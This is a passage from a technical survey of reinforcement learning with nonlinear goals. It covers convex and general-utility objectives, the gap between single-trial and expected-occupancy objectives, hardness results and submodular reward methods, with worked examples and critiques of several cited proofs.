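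The threshold $Q$ makes the phases grow at the right rate. At time $\tau$, each new outcome changes the average by a fraction of about $1/\tau$. After $n$ steps of a phase, the gradient has moved by an amount proportional to $n/\tau$, and the running total of these amounts is proportional to $n^2/\tau$. The total reaches $Q$, which ends the phase, when $n$ is proportional to $\sqrt\tau$. For a smooth version of the two-station goal, $g(w)=1-\tfrac12\sum_k(w_k-\tfrac12)^2$, Cheung suggests setting $Q=L\approx0.71$. A phase then lasts about 100 steps near step 5,000 and about 1,000 steps near step 500,000.

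If $g$ is $\beta$-smooth, the regret with this setting is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\beta L}\,\|\mathbf 1_K\|^{3/2}D+L\,\|\mathbf 1_K\|\,D\sqrt{\Gamma SA}}{\sqrt T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The proof treats each new outcome as a Frank-Wolfe step of size $1/t$. Each change of phase costs a bounded amount, for travel and for having used an outdated reward, and there are only about $\sqrt T$ phases. For a linear $g$ the first term disappears, which leaves the usual bound for UCRL2.

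If $g$ has kinks, Cheung's bound falls only as $T^{-1/3}$. The same rate applies to entropy, which the algorithm has to smooth. The preprint left open whether $T^{-1/3}$ is the best possible rate for such goals.

One of three reviewers doubted whether the objective was useful for multi-objective decisions in general, according to NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2019). One reason for doubt is that the designer must know $g$ in advance, and choosing it is often the hard part when objectives conflict.

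### Budgets and limits over many episodes

*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) analyses two problems in which the agent restarts after each episode. In the concave-convex setting, the agent maximises a concave function while keeping the expected values of several quantities within a convex set. In the knapsack setting, it has a fixed budget of each resource for the whole learning process.

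The two settings differ because a policy can meet a limit in expectation and still exceed it in a given run. Suppose going left in the two-room example uses one unit of fuel, and the agent has 600 units for 1,000 episodes. With $p=0.6$ it uses 600 units on average, but it exceeds the limit almost half the time. Agrawal and Devanur suggest aiming for a slightly tighter limit. With $p=0.57$ the chance of using more than 600 units falls to about 3%.

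*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy used during learning to keep its expected costs within set limits. The utility is a smooth version of the largest weighted shortfall among several returns, each measured against the best value that a safe policy could achieve. After $T$ episodes, the policy recovered from the average occupancy measure is within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the optimum, and with high probability every policy used during learning has met the limits. The agent must start with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a car, and must know that policy's costs. Without this knowledge, the total violation is at most a constant. Because the limits apply to expected costs, a single episode can still exceed them.

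### Goals that change every day

In another line of work, the goal may change arbitrarily between episodes, and the agent learns the new goal only after acting. Its regret measures how much worse it does than the best fixed policy in hindsight. In 2019, Aviv Rosenberg and Yishay Mansour allowed a limited form of nonlinearity. According to *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025), the losses in that work could change, but the objective was a fixed, known convex function of each episode's expected total loss. Moreno and colleagues let the objective be any convex function of the occupancy measure with bounded slope, and let it change every episode.

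One of their motivating cases is an energy company that controls many water heaters or electric vehicles. Their average consumption should match a target that changes daily with the supply of energy. The expected occupancy measure is appropriate here because random differences between thousands of devices largely cancel out. (A single short run has no such crowd to average over.)

Greedy MD-CURL, an earlier online algorithm by Moreno and colleagues, assumed that the agent knew how the environment responds to its actions, apart from some external noise. Actions don't affect that noise, so the agent could learn about it without exploring. When all the transition probabilities are unknown, an agent that trusts its estimates can get stuck. Suppose a door opens half the time, but the agent's only attempt failed. The agent then estimates that the door never opens, so it doesn't try again and never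 corrects the error. Its estimates improve for places it visits often, but the best policy may depend on places it avoids.

The 2025 algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the shadow reward of state-action pairs whose transitions the agent still knows poorly, then takes one mirror descent step in the estimated model. Each update has a closed-form solution, so it takes less computation than UCRL2's planning step. The total regret after $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt T$, which is the first near-optimal bound for changing convex goals without prior knowledge of the transitions. If the goal stays the same, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for an average error of $\varepsilon$, the rate that Zahavy and colleagues conjectured for their game.

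This result requires the agent to see the whole loss function after each episode. Moreno and colleagues also study a harder case in which it sees only one number, the loss of its own occupancy measure. They still prove that the average regret goes to zero, but one of their two algorithms requires a known environment, and the other requires every transition probability to be above some positive constant.

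### Learning from features

All these bounds for environments with states assume that the agent can store estimates for every state. Lin and colleagues remove this requirement for bilinear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s').$$

The agent knows the feature vectors $\phi$ and $\psi$ and has to learn only the matrix $M$. With ten features on each side, $M$ has 100 entries, whereas a full table for 1,000 states and five actions has five million.

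The same structure simplifies the occupancy measure. Let $\omega_{h-1}$ be the expected value of $\phi$ at step $h-1$ under the current policy. Then for $h\ge2$

$$d_h(s,a)=\pi_h(a|s)\;\omega_{h-1}^\top M\,\psi(s),$$

so the agent can compute the occupancy of any state from $M$ and a short vector. In each iteration, it estimates both, calculates the shadow reward, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the action values, and makes actions with high values more likely.

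The on-policy version estimates $\omega$ by averaging features over new runs of the current policy. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs each, or about $1/\varepsilon^4$ runs in total.

The off-policy version makes only one run per iteration and keeps all the earlier ones. Averaging the features of all these runs would describe the old policies rather than the current one. Suppose the agent in the two-room example has stored 90 runs to the left and 10 to the right, and its current policy has $p=\tfrac12$. The stored average puts the agent in the left room 90% of the time instead of 50%.

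Backward feature regression avoids this error. For a target step $h$, let $G_t(s)$ be the expected feature vector at step $h$ if the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and follows the current policy from there.

1. At step $h$, compute $G_h(s)$ by averaging $\phi(s,a)$ over the current policy's actions.
2. For the step before, use the stored transitions to predict $G_h(s')$ from $\phi(s,a)$ by linear regression.
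3. Average these predictions over the current policy's actions to get $G_{h-1}(s)$.
4. Repeat back to step 1 of the episode, then average over the starting states to get $\omega_h$.

In the example, let the feature be 1 in the left room and 0 in the right. The regression estimates 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Weighting these by the current policy gives $\tfrac12$, the correct answer. Data from older policies are still usable because the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, and the current policy enters separately in step 3.

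With this method, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough, up to a projection error. Repeated updates would make the policy increasingly complicated, so the algorithm replaces each new policy with a nearby one from a limited class. This replacement causes the projection error, which depends on how expressive the class is and does not shrink with more data.

Lin and colleagues also cover linear MDPs, in which the agent knows $\phi$ but not $\psi$. The transition model then has an unknown vector for every state, but the algorithm stores estimates only for states it has reached.

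The utility must be smooth, and each entry of the shadow reward may depend only on the occupancy of its own state-action pair. A relaxed version allows dependence on a few pairs. Smoothed entropy and squared distance to an expert meet these conditions. Li and colleagues' utility does not, because each entry of its shadow reward depends on entire returns.

Lin and colleagues also define the utility as a sum over time steps, with a separate function of the occupancy measure at each step, as do Moreno and colleagues. This changes what it means to explore evenly. An agent that always alternates between two rooms spends half its time in each, but its location at any given step is certain, so the entropies at each step sum to zero.

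### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

The table shows how much experience each method needs for an average error of $\varepsilon$, without constants and logarithms:

| Method | Setting | Main assumptions | Nonlinear goal | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Devanur | bandit, one stream | bounded slope | $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Cheung | finite states, one stream | finite diameter, smooth goal | $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
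| Cheung | finite states, one stream | finite diameter, goal with kinks | $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Moreno and colleagues (2025) | finite states, episodes | bounded slope, loss revealed after each episode | $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lin and colleagues, on-policy | bilinear, episodes | known features, smooth goal | $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
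| Lin and colleagues, off-policy | bilinear or linear, episodes | the same, and a limited policy class | $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, plus projection error | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

In most rows, a nonlinear goal has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as an ordinary reward, but the other factors can be much larger. In Lin and colleagues' off-policy bounds, the nonlinearity adds a term proportional to the square of the utility's smoothness constant, which is zero for an ordinary reward. With $n$ features, this term has an extra factor of about $n^2$ in bilinear MDPs and $n^5$ in linear ones (100 and 100,000 for ten features). These are upper bounds, so a better analysis might reduce the factors.

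## What changes when the agent gets only one run?

Most of the guarantees so far apply the utility to the expected occupancy measure, which is an average over infinitely many runs. But a trading strategy is run in the market only once, and its owner cares how that run turns out. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) show that when the utility is nonlinear, applying it to the average over runs and applying it to a single run give different objectives, which can have different optimal policies.

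### Two places to take the average

Let $\hat d$ be the share of time the agent actually spends in each state during one run. It varies from run to run, and its average is the occupancy measure $d_\pi$. A designer can average the visits and then apply the utility, or apply the utility to each run and then average the scores:

$$F\big(\mathbb E[\hat d]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E\big[F(\hat d)\big].$$

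The left side is the expected-occupancy objective, and the right side is the single-trial objective. For a linear utility they are equal, because $\mathbb E[r\cdot\hat d]=r\cdot\mathbb E[\hat d]$, so ordinary reinforcement learning never has to choose between them. For a concave utility, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E\big[F(\hat d)\big]\le F\big(\mathbb E[\hat d]\big),$$

and if $F$ is strictly concave, the two are equal only when every run produces the same shares. For a convex $F$ the inequality is reversed.

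In the two-room example, every run stays in a single room, so its entropy is 0.325 whatever $p$ is. The single-trial objective therefore has the same value for every policy, while the expected-occupancy objective reaches 0.949 at $p=\tfrac12$. The mixture policies that Frank-Wolfe produces don't raise the single-trial objective either.

The objectives can also have different optimal policies. In the earlier example of an expert who goes left 80% of the time, if the utility is minus the squared distance, a run to the left scores −0.065 and a run to the right scores −1.037. The best policy for the single-trial objective is therefore always to go left, while copying the expert's 80% scores −0.259 on average.

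Mutti and colleagues list linear constraints among the cases in which the two objectives agree. They agree only if the constraint applies to the average over runs. With the earlier limit of 0.6 on time in the left room, the best policy exceeds the limit in two-thirds of its runs.

### How large is the error?

If the designer scores the pooled visits of several independent runs, the gap shrinks. For entropy in the two-room example with $p=\tfrac12$:

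| Runs pooled | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.637 |
| 10 | 0.901 |
| 100 | 0.944 |
| infinitely many | 0.949 |

Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the expected-occupancy objective when the score will come from $n$ runs of $T$ steps. Suppose $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the total change in the shares. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

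$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The proof splits the loss into the gap between the two objectives for the policy that is best over $n$ runs, and the same gap for the policy that the designer chose. Each gap is at most $L$ times the average distance between observed and expected shares, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

The bound is very loose. With three states, six steps and $\delta=0.05$, it takes about 5,300 runs to fall below $2L$, which the loss can never exceed anyway. The factor $T$ is unnecessary because the shares are already averages over time. The confidence level is unnecessary too, since both objectives are averages and the loss is a fixed number. Adding up the standard deviations of the observed shares gives a simpler bound of $2L\sqrt{S/n}$. (Entropy has no finite $L$, so either bound requires smoothing it.)

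### Does a longer run help?

Whether one infinitely long run can replace many short ones depends on the environment and on discounting, as Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) had suggested in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* that the gap between one run and many fades when the horizon is infinite.

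Suppose the shares are long-run and undiscounted. If every policy eventually leads to a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting, the shares in one endless run converge to the expected ones, so the two objectives are equal for every stationary policy and every bounded, continuous $F$. But if the agent can end up in one of several regions without exits, a gap can remain however long the run is. Santos and colleagues use the two-room example as their counterexample.

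With discounting, a gap usually remains even if the agent can move around freely, because the early steps count most. At a discount of 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight. For a utility that curves downwards by at least $c$ in every direction, Santos and colleagues prove that with $K$ runs

$$F(d_\pi)-\mathbb E\big[F(\hat d_K)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{c}{2K}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d(s,a)\big],$$

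where $\hat d_K$ is the average of the runs' shares and $\hat d$ comes from a single run. If $F$ is minus the sum of squared state shares, the bound is exact. In the two-room example at $p=\tfrac12$, the gap is 0.405 for one run and about 0.04 for ten.

Santos and colleagues also simulated three small environments, then added a small chance of jumping to any other state at each step. The jumps removed the gap for long-run shares but not for discounted ones. For the gap to close, the run must also be long compared with the time between jumps. If an agent leaves its room once in 1,000 steps on average, it has a 90% chance of staying there for an entire 100-step run.

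### An ordinary problem whose states are histories

Mutti and colleagues show how to optimise the single-trial objective exactly by turning it into an ordinary MDP. Each state of the new MDP is the complete history of the run so far, and each action extends that history by one step. The only reward comes at the end of the run and equals $F(\hat d)$. The expected return is then $\mathbb E[F(\hat d)]$, so dynamic programming works again. Like any ordinary MDP, the new one has a deterministic optimal policy, but in the original environment that policy's actions depend on the history.

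The drawback is that the number of histories exceeds $S^T$, which is $10^{20}$ with 10 states and 20 steps. Because $F$ doesn't depend on the order of the visits, the agent needs to know only its current state and how often it has visited each state. That leaves about 10 million possible sets of final counts in this example, but this number also grows exponentially if the numbers of states and steps increase together.

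### Why memory helps

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, illustrate the value of memory with two rooms that the agent can leave. The agent starts in a hall between them and has time for exactly two visits. If its policy depends only on its current position, it can do no better than choose a room at random each time, so in half the runs it visits the same room twice. An agent that remembers its first choice visits both rooms in every run.

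A clock would be enough here, because the agent could go left on the first visit and right on the second. In any deterministic environment, the best plan for one run is a fixed sequence of actions, which a policy can follow by looking at the time. The agent needs memory when chance affects what happens. Suppose that on the first visit, a gust of wind blows the agent into the left room with probability 0.6 and into the right room otherwise. An agent with memory then goes to the other room, so it sees both in every run. An agent with only a clock does best by always going right on the second visit, and it sees both rooms in 60% of runs.

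Randomising can help a policy without memory only if it must use the same rule at every step. Otherwise, a run reaches a given state at a given time at most once, so the average score is linear in the action probabilities there, and some single action is always at least as good as a random choice. Mutti and colleagues therefore seem to be wrong when they argue that the best policy without memory must randomise, choosing each action as often as the best policy with memory does in that state at that time. In the wind example, such a policy would go right 60% of the time and see both rooms in only 52% of runs, compared with 60% for the best policy without memory. Their main conclusion still holds, since memory raises the success rate to 100%.

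How much memory the agent needs depends on the environment. In a three-state version of the two rooms, Mutti and colleagues find that remembering the last two states is enough. In River Swim, where the agent has to move against a current, it does worse if it remembers less than the whole run, because it has to compensate for the states it happened to visit on the way.

The journal paper by Mutti and colleagues extends this to several runs with a common score. If the runs happen one after another and the agent remembers them all, they amount to one long run. If they happen at the same time and the agents communicate, one can treat the group as a single agent, although the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of runs. In both cases, some optimal policy is deterministic.

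If the agents follow copies of the same policy and can't communicate, they may have to randomise. Two copies of "always left" have a pooled entropy of 0.325, while two agents that each flip a coin average 0.637. (Giving the agents different policies, as De Paola and colleagues do, also solves this problem.)

### Three small experiments

Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy for a single run with the best policy for the expected-occupancy objective. They computed both from known transition probabilities and evaluated them over 1,000 runs.

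- **Exploration:** The environment has three states and a run lasts six steps. The single-run policy visited the states equally often every time, which gives the maximum entropy, $\log 3$. The other policy randomises in all three states, so some of its runs were uneven.
- **Imitation:** The expert spends a third of its time in one state and two-thirds in another, and a run lasts 12 steps. The single-run policy matched these shares exactly in every run, while the other policy sometimes missed them. For comparison, if the 12 positions were independent draws from the expert's distribution, only 24% of runs would match exactly.
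- **Risk:** In a run of five steps, the agent chooses between a safe state with a low reward and a risky state with a high one, and may land in a third state that pays nothing. The single-run policy adapts to its luck so far and scored significantly higher.

The risk experiment uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a level of 0.4, which is the average of the worst 40% of outcomes. Mutti and colleagues apply it to $r\cdot\hat d$, but each run gives only one value of $r\cdot\hat d$, so it is unclear which outcomes they average. If the outcomes are the steps of the run, the score is the average reward over the worst two of the five steps. This score is a convex function of the visits, so Jensen's inequality is reversed and the single-trial objective has the higher value.

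The experiments confirm that the wrong objective can produce a worse policy. They are little evidence of how large the loss would be in realistic problems, because Mutti and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest possible environments.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. The proof that Mutti and colleagues sketch for entropy relies on the doubtful averaging step described above, but a simpler argument also proves it. Suppose the agent moves through a map of one-way streets with $S$ junctions and has time to visit $S$ of them. It can reach the maximum entropy, $\log S$, only if some route passes through every junction exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is known to be NP-hard.

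Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that a smooth convex cost doesn't make the problem easier. Their agent passes through a sequence of states and at each one either adds a given number to a sum or skips it. The cost is the squared difference between the sum and a target, so it can be zero only if some of the numbers add up to the target exactly. Checking whether any of them do is NP-hard too.

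The same task is easy under the expected-occupancy objective. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, and the target is 10. Including each number with probability 0.625 gives an expected sum of 10, so the loss is zero. In a single run, the closest possible sum is 11, which gives a loss of 1.

Computation is a greater difficulty than the amount of data needed. In their journal paper, Mutti and colleagues assume a planner that solves any known single-run problem exactly. With this planner, when $F$ is known and the transitions are not, total regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order $T^2S\sqrt{AK}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The best possible rate for ordinary rewards is $\sqrt{TSAK}$, which grows equally fast in $K$.

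### Planning during the run

An agent that gets only one run doesn't need a plan for every possible history. Santos and colleagues use this fact in a method for discounted objectives. The agent tracks the current state and a running total of discounted visits to each state-action pair, and it aims to minimize $f$ of the totals at the end of the run. Cutting an infinite run off after $H$ steps adds an error of at most $8L\gamma^H$, which is about $0.0002L$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=100$.

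The running total contains everything the agent needs to know about the past. For $\gamma=0.9$, every history gives a different total, so using the total doesn't reduce the number of cases, but it is easier to store and update than a list of past states.

The agent chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. At each step it does the following:

1. Simulate many possible continuations from the current state and running total, spending more simulations on actions that have done well so far.
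2. Score each continuation by the cost of the whole run, including the part that has already happened.
3. Take the action with the best average score, observe the next state, and start again from there.

With enough simulations, the search finds the optimal action. Santos and colleagues used 4,000 simulations per step and ran each setting ten times. They compared the search with random actions and with the exact optimum for the expected-occupancy objective. The table shows the average cost of a single run for some of the tasks:

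| Task | Random | Expected-occupancy optimum | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, small test environment | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration, Frozen Lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, Frozen Lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the largest of three costs | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search did better on every task except imitation in Taxi, where it tied. But it needs a simulator of the environment, and the running total has an entry for every state-action pair, which is impractical in large problems.

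### The same choice with several objectives

Researchers who study agents with several rewards have names for this distinction. If $R$ is the vector of total rewards in a run and $W$ combines them into one score, $W(\mathbb E[R])$ is the scalarised expected return and $\mathbb E[W(R)]$ is the expected scalarised return. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) study the expected scalarised return in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*.

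In their example, a taxi serves two neighbourhoods and has three time steps left. It can complete three rides in the first, two in the second, or one in each. Let $W$ be the square root of the product of the two ride totals, which rewards balance. One ride in each neighbourhood scores 1, and the other two plans score 0. A coin flip between those two plans gives expected totals of 1.5 and 1, so its scalarised expected return is $\sqrt{1.5 \times 1} \approx 1.22$. This is higher than the balanced plan's return, even though every run of the coin-flip policy leaves one neighbourhood without a taxi and scores 0.

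The best action depends on the rewards collected so far. Suppose $W$ is the product of two totals, and the agent can still earn either $(1,1)$ or $(10,0)$. With nothing collected yet, $(1,1)$ is better. If it already has $(0,10)$, then $(10,0)$ raises the product to 100, while $(1,1)$ raises it only to 11. Peng and colleagues therefore add the accumulated reward $R$ and the number of remaining steps $t$ to Bellman's equation:

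$$V(s,R,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V\big(s',\,R+\gamma^{T-t}r(s,a),\,t-1\big),\qquad V(s,R,0)=W(R).$$

Their algorithm, RAVI, rounds the accumulated rewards to a grid with spacing $\alpha$. With $m$ objectives, its running time is of order $S^2A\,(T/\alpha)^m$, which is exponential only in the number of objectives. If $W$ is smooth, a fine enough grid brings the result as close to the optimum as desired. A goal such as even exploration would need a separate objective for each state, so the running time would be exponential in the number of states, which is consistent with the hardness results.

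In a simulated taxi task with five queues of passengers, RAVI scored 2.31 on the balanced goal (the fifth root of the product), and the best competing method scored 1.18. A policy based on a fixed weighted sum scored 0. But with two queues and the goal of maximising the smaller total, RAVI scored 3.00, while a method that simply switched between the queues averaged 4.07. The experiments used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires.

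### Which objective to use

The single-trial objective suits cases where a good run can't make up for a bad one. Mutti and colleagues mention trading, medical treatment and autonomous driving. A patient who receives an unbalanced treatment isn't helped when another patient's treatment is unbalanced in the opposite direction.

The expected-occupancy objective is suitable when the results of many runs add up, such as when an energy company controls thousands of water heaters or an agent collects data over many episodes. With only a few runs, the designer can score their pooled visits directly.

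Imitation can call for either objective. A household robot that should divide its time as its owner does has to match the owner's proportions every day, whereas a traffic simulator has to match human drivers' proportions across all its cars. If each simulated driver maximised the single-trial score in the earlier imitation example, none would go right, although 20% of human drivers do.

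## What if the objective is submodular or not concave?

Planning for a single run is hard because the value of a visit can depend on everything the agent has done before. In many such problems this dependence has a simple form, where a visit is worth less if the agent has already seen similar places. For example, a drone that photographs a forest gains little by returning to an area it has just covered.

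### Diminishing returns

Suppose two viewpoints cover 5 hectares each but overlap, so that together they cover 7. The second viewpoint is worth 5 on its own but adds only 2 to a run that already includes the first. A set function $F$ assigns a number to every set of visits. It is submodular if, for all sets $A\subseteq B$ and every visit $v$ outside $B$,

$$F(A\cup\{v\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{v\})-F(B).$$

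Each side is a marginal gain, the amount $v$ adds to the value of the visits already in the set. If marginal gains are never negative, $F$ is monotone. If they don't depend on the other visits, $F$ is additive, like an ordinary sum of rewards.

Submodular and concave functions both capture diminishing returns, but a submodular $F$ depends on the visits in each run, whereas a concave utility depends on the expected occupancy measure. Consider an agent that has time for two visits. One policy picks a viewpoint by a coin flip and stays there for both visits, which always covers 5 hectares. Another picks the first viewpoint by a coin flip and then moves to the other one, which always covers 7. Both policies put the agent at each viewpoint with probability one half at each step, so every function of the expected occupancy measure gives them the same value.

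### Submodular reinforcement learning

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, study runs of $H$ steps. Each element of a run $\tau$ is a pair of a time and a state, and the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[F(\tau)\big]$$

for a monotone submodular $F$. If $F$ ignores the times, returning to a state earns nothing.

If the agent could choose any $k$ elements, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the element with the largest marginal gain would work well. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) gives the classical proof that this method achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the optimal value, about 63%. At any step, adding all $k$ elements of the best set would close the remaining gap to the optimum, so by diminishing returns at least one of them alone closes $1/k$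 of it, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After $k$ steps, at most $(1-1/k)^k\le 1/e$ of the initial gap is left.

But an agent can't jump to any state. If one corridor offers a gain of 1 immediately and another offers nothing at first but 100 later, a greedy agent takes the first and gets 1% of the optimum. Dynamic programming solves this problem when rewards are additive. For submodular rewards, Prajapat and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum. This holds even in deterministic environments, where a policy that depends only on the state and the time can be optimal, so neither randomness nor a need for memory causes the difficulty.

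The proof builds on the group Steiner problem. Given a network and several groups of nodes, the task is to find the cheapest tree that connects a starting node to at least one node in every group. Let $F$ be the number of groups that a walk has reached, which is monotone and submodular. Now suppose a fast algorithm could always find a walk worth at least half of the best one:

1. With 1,000 groups, the first walk would reach at least 500, the second at least half of the rest, and so on. Ten walks would reach them all.
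2. Each walk needs to be at most twice as long as the cheapest tree, because a walk can follow every branch there and back.
3. The ten walks share a starting node, so together they connect all the groups at no more than 20 times the lowest cost. In general, this factor grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

Earlier work showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much below the square of that logarithm, so the assumed algorithm can't exist. The same argument rules out any other constant share.

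### Rewarding marginal gains

Prajapat and colleagues also propose a practical method, SubPO, which makes no such promise in general. It is a policy gradient method in which the reward for reaching a state is its marginal gain, given the run so far:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\big(G_i-b_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)\Big],\qquad G_i=F(\tau)-F(\tau_{0:i}).$$

Here $\tau_{0:i}$ is the run up to step $i$, so $G_i$ is the sum of the marginal gains after that step. The baseline $b_i$, which may depend only on $\tau_{0:i}$, reduces noise without changing the average. If the agent visits the first viewpoint, then the second, then the first again, the marginal gains are 5, 2 and 0, which add up to the value of the run, 7. Before subtracting the baseline, the credit is 7 for the first action, 2 for the second and 0 for the third.

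Prajapat and colleagues call this greedy, but each action gets credit for all later gains. The agent can therefore learn to take the corridor with the delayed gain of 100. The formula is valid for any set function, submodular or not.

They give two cases in which the method keeps a constant-factor guarantee. In the first, each action leads to its own state from anywhere with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise to a random other state. The policy chooses actions by the time alone. The expected reward then has diminishing returns in the action probabilities, a property called DR-submodularity. A variant of Frank-Wolfe achieves $1-1/e$ of the optimum, and every stationary point is worth at least half. With two visits and $\varepsilon=0$, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of choosing the first viewpoint at each step. The expected coverage is

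$$J=5+2\,(x+y-2xy).$$

At $x=y=\tfrac12$ both derivatives are zero, so gradient ascent can stop there with a coverage of 6 out of a possible 7.

The second case allows any dynamics but limits the curvature of $F$, which measures how much of an element's value the other elements can take away:

$$c=1-\min_{A,\,v\notin A}\frac{F(A\cup\{v\})-F(A)}{F(\{v\})}.$$

For the two viewpoints, $c=1-\tfrac25=0.6$. Prajapat and colleagues state that SubPO achieves at least $1-c$ of the optimum, here 40%. In their proof, they assume that a stationary point for $F$ is also stationary for the additive reward $F(\{s\})$, which doesn't follow. Suppose two actions have values of 3 and 2 under $F$, and 3 and 4 under the additive reward. This is possible with $c=0.5$, and the best action under $F$ is then not the best under the additive reward.

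The bound does hold for the policy that is optimal for the additive reward. For any run, $F$ is at most the additive score and at least $1-c$ times that score, so choosing the policy by the additive score loses at most a fraction $c$ of the best achievable $F$. Dutta and colleagues report that when any $k$ elements can be chosen, the best possible guarantee is $1-c/e$, or 78% for the same curvature.

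If a second visit to a place adds nothing, $c=1$ and the guarantee is vacuous. This holds in most of Prajapat and colleagues' own experiments.

### What the experiments show

The discrete experiments used a grid of 900 states and episodes of 40 steps, with 20 training runs in each of ten randomly generated environments. In one task, a drone had to cover the areas of a sanctuary in Cameroon where gorillas nest most densely. An agent trained on the additive reward stayed over one dense area because it was rewarded again for the same nests at every step. An agent trained with SubPO spread out its visits. A version of SubPO without memory did about as well as one with memory and learned from fewer samples.

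Memory helped in two other tasks. The version without memory did slightly worse when the agent had to collect set numbers of four kinds of item and one action in ten was random. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, the version with memory learned to visit both rooms, while the version without it explored mainly one. A policy based only on position and time could also have visited both, but training didn't find such a policy.

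SubPO also worked with continuous states. A simulated racing car, rewarded for the area of track its camera had seen, learned to complete a lap with 13 turns after about 6,000 training updates, roughly an hour on one processor core. A penalty for hitting the walls and a precomputed racing line helped it learn. A four-legged robot took about six hours to learn to walk around and cover its surroundings. Under the additive reward, both agents ended up staying in one place.

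Staying in one place is a good policy for that additive reward, so these comparisons mainly show that the additive reward was the wrong one to use. They don't show that SubPO explores better than methods designed for exploration.

### Rewards for combinations

Some states are worth more when visited together, as when a door needs two keys or atoms are useful only once combined into a molecule. A set function with increasing marginal gains like these is supermodular. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) covers submodular rewards, supermodular rewards and sums of the two. Every set function can be written as such a sum, although finding the two parts can be difficult.

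They also show that every single-trial problem from convex reinforcement learning can be written with a set function. But they incorrectly list the entropy of a run's visits, computed from each state's share of the visits so far, as submodular. A single visit has an entropy of 0, and visits to two different states have an entropy of $\log 2$, so the second visit adds more than the first. Dividing each state's visit count by the final length of the run instead restores diminishing returns, but further visits to a common state can then lower the score, so the guarantees for monotone rewards don't cover this version.

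Their method replaces $F$ with an additive function that equals $F$ at the current run and is nowhere above it. They call its weights a semi-gradient. For a submodular $F$, one lists the visits of the current run first and all other possible visits afterwards, and gives each its marginal gain in that order. If the current run contains only the first viewpoint, the rewards are 5 for the first and 2 for the second. In a deterministic environment, the method then repeats two steps:

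1. Compute the additive lower bound at the current run.
2. Solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem with these rewards, and make the solution the current run.

The new run is at least as good as the old one, because its true value is at least its additive score, which is at least the old run's value. A full step using the shadow reward of a concave utility could overshoot. A step using a lower bound can't, but it can miss a better run. Suppose two viewpoints are worth 5 and 6 separately and 8 together, and the agent can reach only one. If it starts from the first, the rewards are 5 for the first and 3 for the second, so it never switches to the better viewpoint.

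The same thing happens with two keys that are worth 1 each alone but 5 together. If the rewards are computed from a run that collects neither key, each key gets a reward of 1, so the pair appears to be worth 2. An agent that already has a run worth 3 will therefore keep it, even though collecting both keys would be worth 5.

When transitions are random, the method averages the bounds over sampled runs. Steady improvement is no longer certain, but De Santi and colleagues prove guarantees that hold after a single iteration. A monotone submodular reward with curvature $k$ loses at most a share $k$ of the optimum. For a monotone supermodular reward, curvature measures how much of an element's largest marginal gain disappears when it is alone (0.75 for the keys), and the loss is at most

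$$\frac{2k-k^2}{1-k}$$

of the optimum. This bound says nothing once $k$ exceeds about 0.38. They also prove that, for mixed rewards whose supermodular part has curvature $k$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than $1-k$ unless P = NP:

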